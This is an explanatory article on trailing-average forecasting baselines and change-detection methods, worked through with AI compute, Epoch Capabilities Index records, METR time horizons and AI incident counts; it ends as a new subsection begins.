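# Trailing-average baselines for AI compute, benchmarks and incidents when trends change

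## What are trailing baselines, and what is a regime change?

A trailing baseline is a forecast of a series based only on its recent past. The forecaster calculates the average, or the average growth, of a stretch of past values (the window) and carries it forward. People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) use this method to forecast the computing power behind new models, test results and counts of reported harm. The method rests on the assumption that the near future will resemble the window. A regime change is a lasting change in the process behind a series or in how people measure it, and it breaks that assumption.

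An insurance analyst in spring 2026 might need to forecast that year's AI incidents. She could use the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public catalogue of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, puts the AIID's count at 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Averaging the two years gives a forecast of 298 for 2026, a fall of nearly a fifth, even though the count has just risen by 55%. If she assumes instead that the count will grow by 55% again, she gets 562. Both calculations are correct, but the second forecast is almost twice the first because it extends the growth rate rather than averaging the yearly counts.

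### Four baselines

Write y(t) for the value of a series in period t, and F(t+h) for the forecast, made at the end of period t, of the value h periods later. The simplest baseline carries the last value forward:

F(t+h) = y(t)

A moving average takes the mean of the last k values:

F(t+h) = [y(t) + y(t−1) + … + y(t−k+1)] / k

The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* gives the example of a business that sets its stock level at the average demand of the past 12 months. This is a moving average with a window of k = 12 months. Every value in the window counts equally, and a value stops counting once it leaves the window.

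An exponentially weighted average avoids that cliff. The forecaster keeps a running figure S and, each time a new value arrives, moves S part of the way towards it:

S(t) = α·y(t) + (1 − α)·S(t−1), and F(t+h) = S(t)

The constant α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the newest value has a weight of one half, the value before it a quarter, the one before that an eighth, and so on. A higher α makes the forecast follow the latest values more closely, including their noise.

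The fourth baseline carries average growth forward, starting from the last value:

F(t+h) = y(t) + h·[y(t) − y(t−k)] / k

Textbooks call this the drift method, and *Introduction to Forecasting* interprets its slope as the average rate of change over the observed history. Many AI quantities multiply from year to year, and for those the forecaster applies the same formula to logarithms:

ln F(t+h) = ln y(t) + h·[ln y(t) − ln y(t−k)] / k

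On a chart with a logarithmic axis, the forecast is a straight line, which means a constant percentage growth rate. It depends only on the first and last values in the window, because the values between them cancel out of the average. Analysts often fit a least-squares line to every point in the window instead. This makes the slope steadier, but the line may not pass through the latest value.

The four baselines can give very different forecasts from the same data. The research institute Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines each AI model's results on many tests into a single score. In the data of 1 September 2026, the highest score any model had reached was 126.2 at the end of 2023, 142.7 a year later and 155.1 at the end of 2025. From those three values, the last-value baseline for the end of 2026 is 155.1. The three-year moving average is 141.3, and the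 exponentially weighted average, starting at the 2023 value with α = 0.5, is 144.8. Carrying the average growth forward gives 169.5, close to the 169.9 on Epoch AI's own least-squares line for 31 December. The record reached 162.5 in June 2026, so three of the four forecasts were already too low with half the year to go.

Two of those three results were almost inevitable. A record high never decreases unless it is revised, so an average of past records can't exceed the latest one. Averages of levels suit series that fluctuate around a stable value, and few AI series do. For a growing series, the sensible baseline is a trailing average of growth, but even that lags when the growth rate rises.

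### Why forecasters want one

A baseline takes a few minutes to calculate and, unlike an expert's judgement, comes out the same for anyone who uses the same data and formula. It is also hard to beat. *Low-hanging fruit* cites a 2014 finding by Morlidge that, across several businesses, half of the forecasts in use did no better than repeating the last value. The forecasters could only have learned this by comparing their forecasts with that simple one.

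Baselines are mainly used for comparison with other forecasting methods. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong, 2001) bases its whole evaluation procedure on the need to test methods against reasonable alternatives. An average error of 10% may be excellent for a series that doubles every few months but poor for one that barely changes, and readers can tell which by comparing it with the baseline's error on the same series.

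### The series

AI compute can mean the number of arithmetic operations in a model's training run, the size of the chip clusters on which developers train and run models, or the money companies spend on those clusters. Developers often don't disclose these figures. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades companies on disclosure, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and Stanford HAI lists compute among the major gaps. Analysts therefore estimate training compute, often by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed the run is thought to have achieved. If the true share was 40% and the analyst assumes 30%, the estimate is a quarter too low. A trend based on such estimates reflects both growth in compute and errors in the assumptions, and their relative contributions change whenever a company stops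 disclosing.

Benchmarks are standard sets of test questions or tasks, and most of them report the share that a model gets right. The share cannot pass 100%, so progress on any one benchmark has to flatten however fast the models improve. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate, meaning that the best models crowd near the top score, within one to three years. The ECI is an attempt to get round this. It draws on 41 benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Overview* explains, and infers how hard each one is from the models that took more than one of them. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* comes from educational testing:

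expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as C passes D. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

The formula also shows that a trailing baseline applied to a raw score can forecast too high, because the score slows as it nears 100% even when capability rises steadily. For ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, Epoch AI estimates a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should then score 25%, one at 145 should score 48%, and one at 150 should score 72%, an average gain of about 23 percentage points per step. Extending that average gives forecasts of roughly 95% at an ECI of 155 and an impossible 119% at 160, while the formula gives 88% and 96%.

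The ECI has no ceiling, but its scale is arbitrary, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and all other scores are relative to those two. Only differences between scores are meaningful. Because Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, new results can change a model's score even if nobody has retested it.

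A frontier series tracks the best score to date, on the ECI or on a single benchmark, and it rises in steps. On Epoch AI's figures, GPT-4 set an ECI record of 126.2 in March 2023 that stood for eleven and a half months, until Claude 3 Opus beat it by 0.3 points. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini raised the record by 6.6 points in a single day. The record did not rise in the ten months to early February 2024, but it rose by more than 16 points in the ten months to the end of 2024.

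The time horizon is a different kind of benchmark result because it is a duration. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures how long tasks take skilled humans, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually half the time. This duration has no upper limit in principle, but in practice the available tasks limit how long a horizon METR can measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. The series also has gaps because METR measures some models well after their release and skips others, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

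Monthly and yearly incident counts include only reports that somebody found and accepted. At the AI Incident Database (AIID), human editors check each submission against a threshold of AI involvement. Stanford HAI says this improves the records but slows additions and tilts the database towards English-language media and prominent cases. The Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, automatically collects news reports in many languages and finds far more incidents. It recorded a peak of 435 in January 2026, when its six-month moving average was 326. Past AIID counts also change as editors add incidents to earlier years, partly because reports arrive late. Our World in Data, which republishes the yearly AIID series in *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), cautions that its figures may not match the database's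 latest totals. The AIID's *Apps and Summaries* page advises users not to treat the database as a static data product.

### Kinds of regime change

A level shift is a one-off jump, after which the series grows as before. A slope change is a lasting change in the growth rate. The ECI is an example of both at once. Epoch AI fits one line to the record-setting models of the older type and another to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The older line rises 6 points a year and the newer one 14. The newer line also starts about 4.7 points above the older one on 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. On these fits, a forecaster who kept using the older line would have been about 4.7 points too low on that day, and the error would have grown by 8 points a year.

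Volatility can also change, so that values scatter more or less widely around the same trend. In the ECI, the four record-breaking steps between GPT-4 and September 2024 ranged from 0.3 to 1.2 points, and the thirteen since then have ranged from 0.3 to 6.6. The average step grew too, so this example doesn't isolate a change in volatility, and four steps are a very small sample. When only volatility changes, the central forecast stays right but the margin of error around it becomes wrong, so a forecaster who checks only the central forecast will miss the change.

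The last kind is a change in measurement. In January 2026 METR replaced its set of tasks with a larger one and, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports, re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had a time horizon under the old set. The estimates changed even though the models had not, but most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the recent growth in time horizons after the update at about tenfold a year, compared with the 3.3-fold implied by METR's earlier doubling time of seven months. The two rates cover different periods, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the new tasks. Some forecasting questions set a rule for such changes in advance. *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, resolves by the most recent official scores at the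 end of the year, even if Epoch AI has rescaled the index by then, so the outcome can depend on changes to the index as well as on the models.

### Measuring the error

The absolute error is the distance between forecast and outcome, in the units of the series. If the insurance analyst had carried the AIID's 2024 count forward to 2025, she would have forecast 233 incidents against an outcome of 362, an absolute error of 129. The percentage error divides this by the outcome, which gives 36%. Percentages allow comparison between large and small series, but they need a scale with a true zero. The last-value forecast of the ECI for the end of 2025 missed by 12.4 points, or 8% of the outcome, but if Epoch AI had anchored its scale at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, the same miss would count as 23%. Also, a forecast of a positive quantity can never be too low by more than 100%, but it can be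 too high by any amount. Averages of percentage errors therefore favor methods that tend to forecast too low, as trailing baselines do whenever growth picks up. Comparing logarithms is fairer for compute, because a forecast of half the true value then counts as the same miss as a forecast of double.

To score many forecasts together, one can average the absolute errors or take the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. Squaring gives large misses extra weight. Errors of 2, 2 and 2 have an average of 2 and a root mean square of 2, while errors of 1, 1 and 4 have the same average but a root mean square of 2.4. This may suit someone for whom one large miss is much worse than several small ones. But Armstrong advises against using the mean square error to compare methods, and when series jump, a single jump could decide the ranking. Another option, the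 mean absolute scaled error, divides a method's average absolute error by that of the last-value baseline on the data used for fitting. It has no units, so it works for both incidents and index points. OTexts' *Further reading* traces it to a 2006 paper by Hyndman and Koehler.

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, and coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. About nine in ten outcomes should fall inside 90% intervals. If far fewer do, the forecaster was too confident, and if all of them do over a long run, the intervals were too wide. Coverage is informative only for outcomes the forecaster had not yet seen. For example, all thirteen record-setting reasoning models lie inside the 90% band that Epoch AI draws around its line, but Epoch AI fitted the line to those same models.

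A backtest checks a forecasting method against outcomes that weren't used to make the forecast. The forecaster applies the method to the data up to a past date, scores the forecast against what came next, then moves the date forward and repeats. If a series is revised later, the backtest should use the figures available at the time, since today's AIID count for 2024 includes incidents entered after that year ended. The window can roll, dropping the oldest value as each new one comes in, or expand, keeping every value. For the ECI at the end of 2025, a one-year rolling window gives growth of 12.4 points a year, while a window expanding from the end of 2023 gives 14.4 because it still includes the large jump of 2024. A longer window is better while the regime holds. If yearly changes vary independently around a fixed mean, averaging four times as many halves the noise in the average. After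 a regime change, the extra years make the forecast slower to reflect the new trend, and an expanding window never drops them.

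## How far does a trailing baseline fall behind after a change?

A forecaster can calculate in advance how far old data will make a forecast lag, at least when the change has a simple shape. The arithmetic is clearest for a series without noise, and adding random errors that average zero scatters the forecasts around the same results.

### Averages of levels

Suppose a series rises by b every period. The newest value in a k-period window is 0 periods old and the oldest is k − 1 periods old, so their average age is (k − 1)/2. On a straight line, the average of the values equals the value at the average age. The moving average therefore lies

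b(k − 1)/2

below the latest value. The series then rises by another b before the next period, so the forecast for that period is too low by

b(k − 1)/2 + b = b(k + 1)/2

Each further period adds another b, so the miss at a horizon of h periods is b[(k − 1)/2 + h]. Nau (2014), in *Forecasting with moving averages*, counts ages from the period being forecast and so gets (k + 1)/2 directly, which means a five-value average trails by three periods. The year-end ECI records for 2023, 2024 and 2025 fit the formula fairly well. They rose by an average of 14.4 points a year, which should put their three-year average 14.4 points below the latest record. The actual gap was 13.8 points, because the record rose faster in 2024 than in 2025.

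Longer windows give smoother averages but lag more. In a Macmillan textbook example with 96 yearly lake levels, a 15-year average lags when the water level changes direction, while a three-year average follows the larger swings better. By the formula, the 15-year average trails a steady trend by eight years and the three-year average by two. Nau compared windows on a series that wandered around a slowly changing mean. The root mean square error was 102 when averaging five values and 118 when averaging 19, almost as bad as the 122 from repeating the last value.

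A trailing average reaches its full lag behind a steady climb only once every value in its window comes from the climb. *Forecasting Theory*, from the University of Texas, uses a simulated series that climbs by 1 per period for ten periods after a flat stretch. At the end of such a climb, half the values in a 20-period window still come from the flat stretch. Without noise, the average is then 7.25 below the latest value, compared with the full lag of 9.5 for an endless climb.

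The exponentially weighted average has no oldest value, but its lag also settles at a fixed size. Each new forecast equals the previous forecast plus α times the previous error e(t). The series meanwhile rises by b, so the next error is

e(t+1) = (1 − α)·e(t) + b

The error stops changing when e = (1 − α)·e + b, which gives e = b/α. A k-period average has an error of b(k + 1)/2, so the two methods lag equally when α = 2/(k + 1). With nine values, or with α = 0.2, the forecast misses by five periods' growth.

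After a level shift, a k-period moving average catches up at an even pace, covering j/k of the jump after j periods and all of it after k. An exponentially weighted average covers 1 − (1 − α)^j of the jump after j periods, so it moves faster at first but never quite catches up. With α = 0.2, it has covered 49% of the jump after three periods and 87% after nine, compared with 33% and 100% for a nine-period moving average.

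Professional forecasters can lag behind a jump about as badly as a simple formula. Pesaran and Smith (2024), in *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns*, give the example of the Bank of England in February 2022. The latest figure for UK inflation was 5.4%, and the Bank forecast 5.5% for the first quarter of 2023. Inflation turned out to be 10.2%, so the Bank missed by 4.7 percentage points. Repeating the latest figure would have missed by 4.8.

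For a series that grows by a constant percentage, an average of levels fails even if nothing changes. Take a count that rises by 55% every year, as the AIID's count did from 2024 to 2025. If it starts at 100, it goes on to 155, 240 and 372. The average of the first three values is 165, only 44% of the fourth. In general, if the series multiplies by g each year, the k-year average is this fraction of next year's value:

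(1/g + 1/g² + … + 1/g^k) / k

The fraction stays the same from year to year, so the gap between the baseline and the actual value grows by 55% a year. A five-year average would reach only 32% of the next value, and even the last value alone would reach 65%. Extending the average yearly increase in the logarithms gives exactly 372.

### Averages of growth

A growth baseline has no lag on a straight line, and its logarithmic version has none under constant percentage growth. It falls behind when the growth rate changes. Suppose the rate has changed once, and a fraction f of the window now lies after the break. Average growth between the endpoints is the total rise divided by the length of the window. A fraction f of that length contributes growth at the new rate, so

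endpoint growth = old rate + f·(new rate − old rate)

A least-squares line responds at a different pace because it gives some parts of the window more weight than others. To find the weights, let v be the position in the window, from 0 at the oldest value to 1 at the newest, with many evenly spaced values in between. With both integrals running from 0 to 1, the least-squares slope is

slope = ∫(v − ½)·y(v) dv / ∫(v − ½)² dv

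The denominator is 1/12. Now imagine a series that is flat except for a single rise of 1 at position u. Every value after u is higher by 1, so the numerator is the integral of (v − ½) from u to 1, which is u(1 − u)/2. Dividing by 1/12 gives the weight of a rise at u:

w(u) = 6u(1 − u)

This is a parabola that starts at 0, peaks at 1.5 in the middle of the window and returns to 0. Any series is a starting value plus a running total of its rises, so the fitted slope is a weighted average of those rises, with weights given by the parabola. The endpoint method gives every rise a weight of 1. Moyhu's *Regression as derivative* (2015), a blog post on trends in time series, gets the same parabola through integration by parts. Watkins, of San José State University's economics department, derives the weights for small samples. With five values, the four rises have weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2.

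The new rate's share of the fitted slope is the area under the parabola over the last fraction f of the window. The parabola is symmetrical, so this equals the area over the first fraction f:

∫ from 0 to f of 6u(1 − u) du = 3f² − 2f³

When a tenth of the window lies after the break, the fitted slope has moved less than 3% of the way to the new rate, while the endpoint average has moved 10%. Both have moved halfway when half the window lies after the break. Beyond that point the fitted slope is closer to the new rate, and it has moved 90% of the way when about 80% of the window lies after the break.

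The ECI provides realistic rates for an example. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the record score grew by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 (90% range 6 to 11) and 15.5 points a year afterwards (13 to 18), based on a single bent line fitted to data up to December 2025. The rates of 6 and 14 points come from its later two-line fit. The example uses the central estimates and is not a record of actual forecasts.

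One year after the break, a quarter of a four-year rolling window falls after it, so f is ¼. The endpoints give 8.3 + ¼ × 7.2 = 10.1 points a year. For the fitted line, 3f² − 2f³ is 0.156, which gives 9.4 points a year. Fitting the line to monthly values would give 9.5, and fitting it to five yearly values, with Watkins' weight of 0.2 on the last change, would give 9.7. After two years, the endpoints and the fitted line both give 11.9.

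The table extends the example to forecasts one and three years ahead. The endpoint forecast starts from the latest value, and the fitted-line forecast extends the line. Growth is in ECI points a year, and each miss is how many points too low the forecast is.

| Years since break | Endpoint growth | Fitted growth | Endpoint miss, 1 year ahead | Endpoint miss, 3 years ahead | Fitted-line miss, 1 year ahead | Fitted-line miss, 3 years ahead |
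|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 7.2 | 21.6 | 7.2 | 21.6 |
| 1 | 10.1 | 9.4 | 5.4 | 16.2 | 10.1 | 22.3 |
| 2 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 3.6 | 10.8 | 7.2 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 13.7 | 14.4 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The error at the end of a forecast grows in proportion to the forecast's length. A forecast made one year after the break misses by 5.4 points for every year ahead, so a three-year forecast misses by about 16 points, roughly as much as the record rose during 2024.

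The fitted line does worse at first because it has two errors. Its slope is too low, and it also ends below the latest value. One year after the break, the series is 7.2 points above where the old trend would have taken it, but the average over the four-year window is only 0.9 points above the old trend. The fitted line passes through that average at the middle of the window. Its slope exceeds the old rate by 1.1 points a year, so it gains another 2.3 points over the remaining two years. It therefore ends about 3.2 points above the old trend and 4.1 below the series. With W as the length of the window in years, the general formula for this gap is

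gap = (new rate − old rate)·W·f(1 − f)²

As a result, one-year forecasts from the fitted line keep getting worse for about eleven months after the break, even though the new rate is steady. Extending the fitted slope from the latest value would avoid the gap and leave a one-year error of 6.1 points.

Whether the endpoint method is more precise than a least-squares slope depends on the type of noise. Watkins shows that it is more precise when a series accumulates independent random changes. The least-squares slope is then 96% as efficient with five values, and its efficiency falls towards 83% as the number of values grows. But if the noise is an independent measurement error in each value, the endpoint method is less precise because it uses only two measurements. With 49 monthly values, its variance would be about 8.5 times that of the fitted slope. ECI scores contain measurement error. GPT-4's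 score of 126.2 has a 90% range of 120.8 to 130.1, and a 4-point error at one end of a four-year window changes endpoint growth by 1 point a year.

An expanding window adjusts more slowly than a rolling one. If it holds four years of data when the trend changes, it takes another four years to adjust halfway, while a four-year rolling window adjusts fully in that time.

A rolling window never catches up if growth keeps accelerating. Both methods then give the growth rate at the middle of the window, which is half a window out of date. If the growth rate rises by 2 points every year, a four-year window always gives a rate 4 points too low. A one-year forecast from the latest value falls 5 points short, because growth also increases during the year ahead.

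### When a growth baseline is too high

The same formulas apply when growth slows, with the signs reversed. If the ECI's growth fell from 15.5 to 8.3 points a year, every shortfall in the table would become an overshoot of the same size. One year after the slowdown, the endpoints would give a growth rate of 13.7 points a year and the fitted line would give 14.4. A three-year forecast from the endpoints would be 16.2 points too high.

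Averages of levels stay too low for as long as the series rises, however slowly, so they don't overshoot in this situation. Their bias changes sign only when the series itself falls, according to the University of Texas notes on moving averages.

For quantities that grow by multiplying, a speedup and an equivalent slowdown produce forecast errors of the same size in logarithms, but not in percentages. If training compute goes from doubling every year to quadrupling, a one-year forecast at the old rate will be half the outcome, an error of 50%. If growth slows from quadrupling to doubling, the forecast will be twice the outcome, an error of 100%.

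A growth baseline can also be too high after an upward level shift. Its starting point includes the jump immediately, but the average also counts the jump as growth until it leaves the window. When growth is measured between the endpoints of a window of W years, a jump of size J adds J/W a year. The step of about 4.7 points between Epoch AI's two separate lines would add 1.2 points a year to a four-year average for four years, then abruptly stop adding anything. If growth were measured with a fitted slope instead, the addition would start near zero, rise to 1.8 points a year when the jump was in the middle of the window, and fall back toward zero.

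### Why prediction intervals are too narrow after a change

Forecasters often set prediction intervals from the scatter of past errors. If those errors follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation s, a 90% interval extends 1.64s on either side of the forecast. Just after a change, nearly all past errors predate it. The new errors may scatter no more widely than the old ones, but each now includes the lag. A lag of s reduces the 90% interval's coverage to 74%, and a lag of 2s reduces it to 36%.

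One large miss doesn't widen the interval much. If the forecaster uses the root mean square of the last 20 errors, and the newest error is three times as large as each of the other 19, the interval becomes only 18% wider.

The problem gets worse at longer horizons. The usual interval around a last-value forecast widens with the square root of the horizon, so it is twice as wide at four periods as at one. Over the same span, the error from growth that the forecast leaves out becomes four times as large. Nau points out that the interval around a simple moving average doesn't widen at all. These formulas also rely on independent errors, while a lagging forecast tends to miss in the same direction many times in a row, as the 19-value average did in Nau's example.

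After a trend changes, new results can fall outside the interval around the old trend. In mid-December 2024, the 90% band around Epoch AI's line for older-type models reached about 139 points, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 142.7 that month. Epoch AI meant the band only for older-type models and drew it in hindsight, using models of that type released up to February 2025. Even with those later releases included, someone who used the top of the band to forecast the overall record would have been 3.5 points too low.

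When volatility rises, the interval can be too narrow even if the central forecast is right. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (Li, Lyu and Wang, 2026) studies forecasts of investment losses, for which banking rules require at least 250 past observations. Suppose an investment's daily volatility doubles, so that its variance quadruples. Twenty-five trading days later, a tenth of a 250-day window comes from after the change, and the average variance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the old one. Volatility is the square root of variance, so the estimate has risen by only 14%, although the true volatility has doubled. In the paper's market data, forecasts from fixed windows adjusted to the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic after substantial delays.

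## How can a forecaster tell that a trend has changed?

A forecaster who knows the date of a break can calculate how far a baseline will lag behind it, but she usually has to infer the break from the same noisy series she is trying to forecast. When she watches a live series, she must decide after each new value whether to keep her old baseline, without the later data that an analyst looking back could use to judge whether and when the series changed. She will sometimes raise a false alarm, and with a given rule she can reduce false alarms only by waiting for more evidence, which delays the detection of real changes.

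### Looking back for a break

The economist Gregory Chow published a simple retrospective test in 1960. The analyst names a date, fits one line to the whole series, and then fits separate lines to the values before and after that date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test asks whether they fit better by more than chance would produce. With n values and k coefficients in each line, the test statistic is

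F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) / k] / [RSS₂ / (n − 2k)]

RSS is the residual sum of squares, the total of the squared errors. RSS₁ comes from the single line and RSS₂ from the two lines together. A large F is evidence of a break.

Chow's thresholds hold only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the data, for instance because a new testing method was introduced that day. If she picks the date where the chart seems to bend, she has in effect tried many dates and kept the best one. With ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 40%.

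The sup-F test allows for the fact that the analyst has searched for the date of the break. The analyst calculates F at every date except those near the ends of the series and compares the largest value with a higher threshold. Donald Andrews worked out such thresholds in 1993. For one coefficient in a large sample, the 5% threshold is about 3.8 when the date is fixed in advance and about 8.7 when the search covers the middle 70% of the series.

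In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to series that break more than once. For each number of breaks, their method finds the dates that give the smallest total RSS, then tests whether adding another break improves the fit by more than chance alone would. There are 156,849 ways to place three breaks among 100 values, but a computer needn't try them all, because it can work out the best way to divide a long stretch from the best ways to divide shorter ones.

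Penalised segmentation chooses the number of breaks and their dates in one step. It minimises

squared misses within all segments + penalty × number of breaks

The PELT algorithm, which Rebecca Killick, Paul Fearnhead and Idris Eckley published in 2012, finds the exact minimum quickly. It moves through the series and stores the lowest score of any division of the data up to each point. It permanently drops a candidate for the latest break once the candidate's score is so high that no future data could make it the best choice.

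Suppose a monthly count averages 20 for 60 months and then 28, with a standard deviation of 6 around each average. If m months have passed since the rise, adding a break at the right date reduces the sum of squared errors by about 8² × 60m/(60 + m). The method adds the break if this reduction exceeds a penalty, commonly 2 × 6² × ln n, where n is the number of months so far. After five months the reduction is about 295 and the penalty is 301, so the method doesn't add the break. After six months the reduction is about 349 and the penalty is 302, so it does. A smaller penalty would detect the rise sooner but would also add more false breaks where there is only noise.

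### Watching as data arrive

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a rule for live data that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Take the same rise from 20 to 28. The forecaster picks the halfway point, 24, and each month adds the count's excess over 24 to a running sum. If the sum would go below zero, she resets it to zero:

S(t) = max[0, S(t−1) + y(t) − 24]

She raises the alarm when S reaches 18. While the average count is 20, S falls by four a month on average and keeps returning to zero. Once the average increases to 28, S rises by four a month on average, so she should expect to wait about five months (18/4 = 4.5). If every count were exactly 28, S would go 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and pass 18 in the fifth month. With counts of 27, 31, 24, 30 and 28, S goes 3, 10, 10, 16, 20, and the alarm also comes in the fifth month. None of those counts would look alarming alone, since even 31 is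 less than two standard deviations above 20.

David Siegmund's approximation gives both the average delay and the average time between false alarms. Let σ be the standard deviation of the counts, h the alarm level and μ their true average, with Δ = (μ − 24)/σ and b = h/σ + 1.166. Then

average months to an alarm = [e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1] / (2Δ²)

The table sets σ to 6. For false alarms μ is 20, and for detection it is 28.

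| Alarm level | Average months between false alarms | Average months to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 34 | 2.9 |
| 18 | 283 | 5.1 |
| 27 | about 2,100 | 7.4 |

Raising the alarm level by 9 adds a little over two months of delay and makes false alarms about eight times rarer. That is a good trade-off, but it depends on how noisy the series is. With a standard deviation of 8, an alarm level of 18 would produce a false alarm about every 52 months rather than every 283. The formula also assumes that the months are independent, so counts that come in bursts will set off more false alarms than it predicts. Small changes take much longer to detect. If the average rose only to 24, the sum would have no upward drift, and the alarm would take about 17 months.

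For a growing series, the forecaster can apply the same rule to her baseline's misses. Trigg's 1964 tracking signal divides an exponentially weighted average of the signed misses by an exponentially weighted average of their sizes. The ratio stays near zero if the baseline is too high about as often as it is too low, and moves towards 1 or −1 if every miss is in the same direction.

Suppose past misses averaged zero, with a typical size of 4, and the baseline then comes out too low by 8 every period. With a weight of 0.2 on the newest miss in both averages, the signal over the first four periods is 0.33, 0.53, 0.66 and 0.74, so a forecaster who acts at 0.6 would act in the third. But a single freak miss of 40 would immediately raise the signal to 0.71, and she couldn't yet tell it from a lasting change. She could also miss a level shift, because the baseline catches up, the misses shrink,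 and the signal can fade before it reaches the threshold.

Bayesian online changepoint detection, in the version that Ryan Adams and David MacKay published in 2007, gives a probability instead of an alarm. It tracks the run length r, the number of periods since the last break, and keeps a probability for every possible value of r. When a new value y arrives, the forecaster works out how likely y was for each run length. She also assumes a fixed chance H of a break in any period, and updates:

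P(run continues to r + 1) ∝ P(r) · p(y | r) · (1 − H)

P(new run starts) ∝ H · Σ P(r) · p(y | r)

She then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

In a simplified version, the average can only change from 20 to 28, H is 2% a month, and events occur independently, so the counts follow a Poisson distribution. If the forecaster starts out certain that the average is still 20, the five counts above raise the probability of a change to 6%, 48%, 51%, 90% and 97%. If 90% is enough for her, she could act a month earlier than with the cumulative sum. But if the real counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, ordinary bad months will raise the probability too much.

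### The bend in the Epoch Capabilities Index

The growth rates of 8.3 and 15.5 points a year for the ECI record came from a retrospective search. Epoch AI started with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, relaxing the index's usual rules to include some from before 2023. The analysis uses only the 17 models that set a record when they came out.

Epoch AI fitted a hinge, two straight lines that meet at the break. It tried 5,000 candidate dates, leaving out the earliest and latest tenth of the data, and kept the one with the smallest residual sum of squares, 8 April 2024. An earlier version adjusted the second line to meet the first instead of fitting both together, and correcting this moved the break by one day.

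A hinge always fits at least as well as a straight line, so Epoch AI compared the two using scores that penalize extra parameters. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k, where k is now the number of parameters in the whole model. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces 2k with k·ln n. A lower score is better on both. The straight line has two parameters, and Epoch AI counted four for the hinge, including the date of the break.

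| Model | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Hinge | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

The hinge model has the better AIC and BIC scores. Epoch AI converts the gaps in these scores into evidence for a break, with an evidence ratio of 13.5 from the AIC and a Bayes factor of 5.7 from the BIC.

Epoch AI estimated the uncertainty by repeating the fit on random resamples of its data. The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 for its date. Epoch AI says that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, and it also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024. But the interval for the ECI date ends more than three weeks before OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, so either the speed-up began before them or the interval is too narrow.

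It may well be too narrow, because only six of the 17 records predate the break. Four of those came within 14 weeks, between 8 December 2021 and 15 March 2022, and the other two, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, came in the following two years. The early scores are also very uncertain. The 90% interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122. Epoch AI reports that its conclusions don't change substantially without the models from before 2023, but leaving those models out removes four of the six early records.

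The AIC and BIC formulas also assume independent errors, and these points aren't independent. A record can't be lower than the one before it, and Epoch AI estimates all the scores jointly, so an error in one benchmark can affect several neighbouring models. In 2,000 random resamples of the 17 records, the hinge had the lower AIC 90% of the time and the lower BIC about 80% of the time. But Epoch AI drew each resample with replacement, so on average a resample contains only about 11 different records, some of them repeated. A more flexible model fits such data more easily, so the percentages probably overstate the support for a break.

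Epoch AI counted the searched date as one parameter. Some criteria designed for series that jump count it as three, which would cut the hinge's lead in AIC from 5.2 points to 1.2. Three is probably too many here, because a hinge is less flexible than a jump, but the example shows how much the result depends on this count.

Epoch AI also points out that it didn't compare the hinge with smooth exponential growth. As a similar check, a quadratic curve, whose slope changes steadily, can be fitted to the published scores for the same 17 records. It has three parameters and gets an AIC of 46.1 and a BIC of 48.6, which are better than the straight line's scores but worse than the hinge's by 2.5 and 1.6 points. The evidence that growth sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did so at a single moment. This matters for a trailing baseline because a rolling window fully catches up after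 a sudden change but keeps lagging if growth accelerates steadily. In April 2026, Epoch AI again reported evidence of an acceleration in the ECI and some other measures after the launch of reasoning models.

### How soon could anyone have known?

Epoch AI's data ran to December 2025, 20 months after the estimated break. That gap isn't purely a detection delay, because nobody was running this test every month. Repeating the search on shorter stretches of the same scores gives a better idea of when the evidence appeared.

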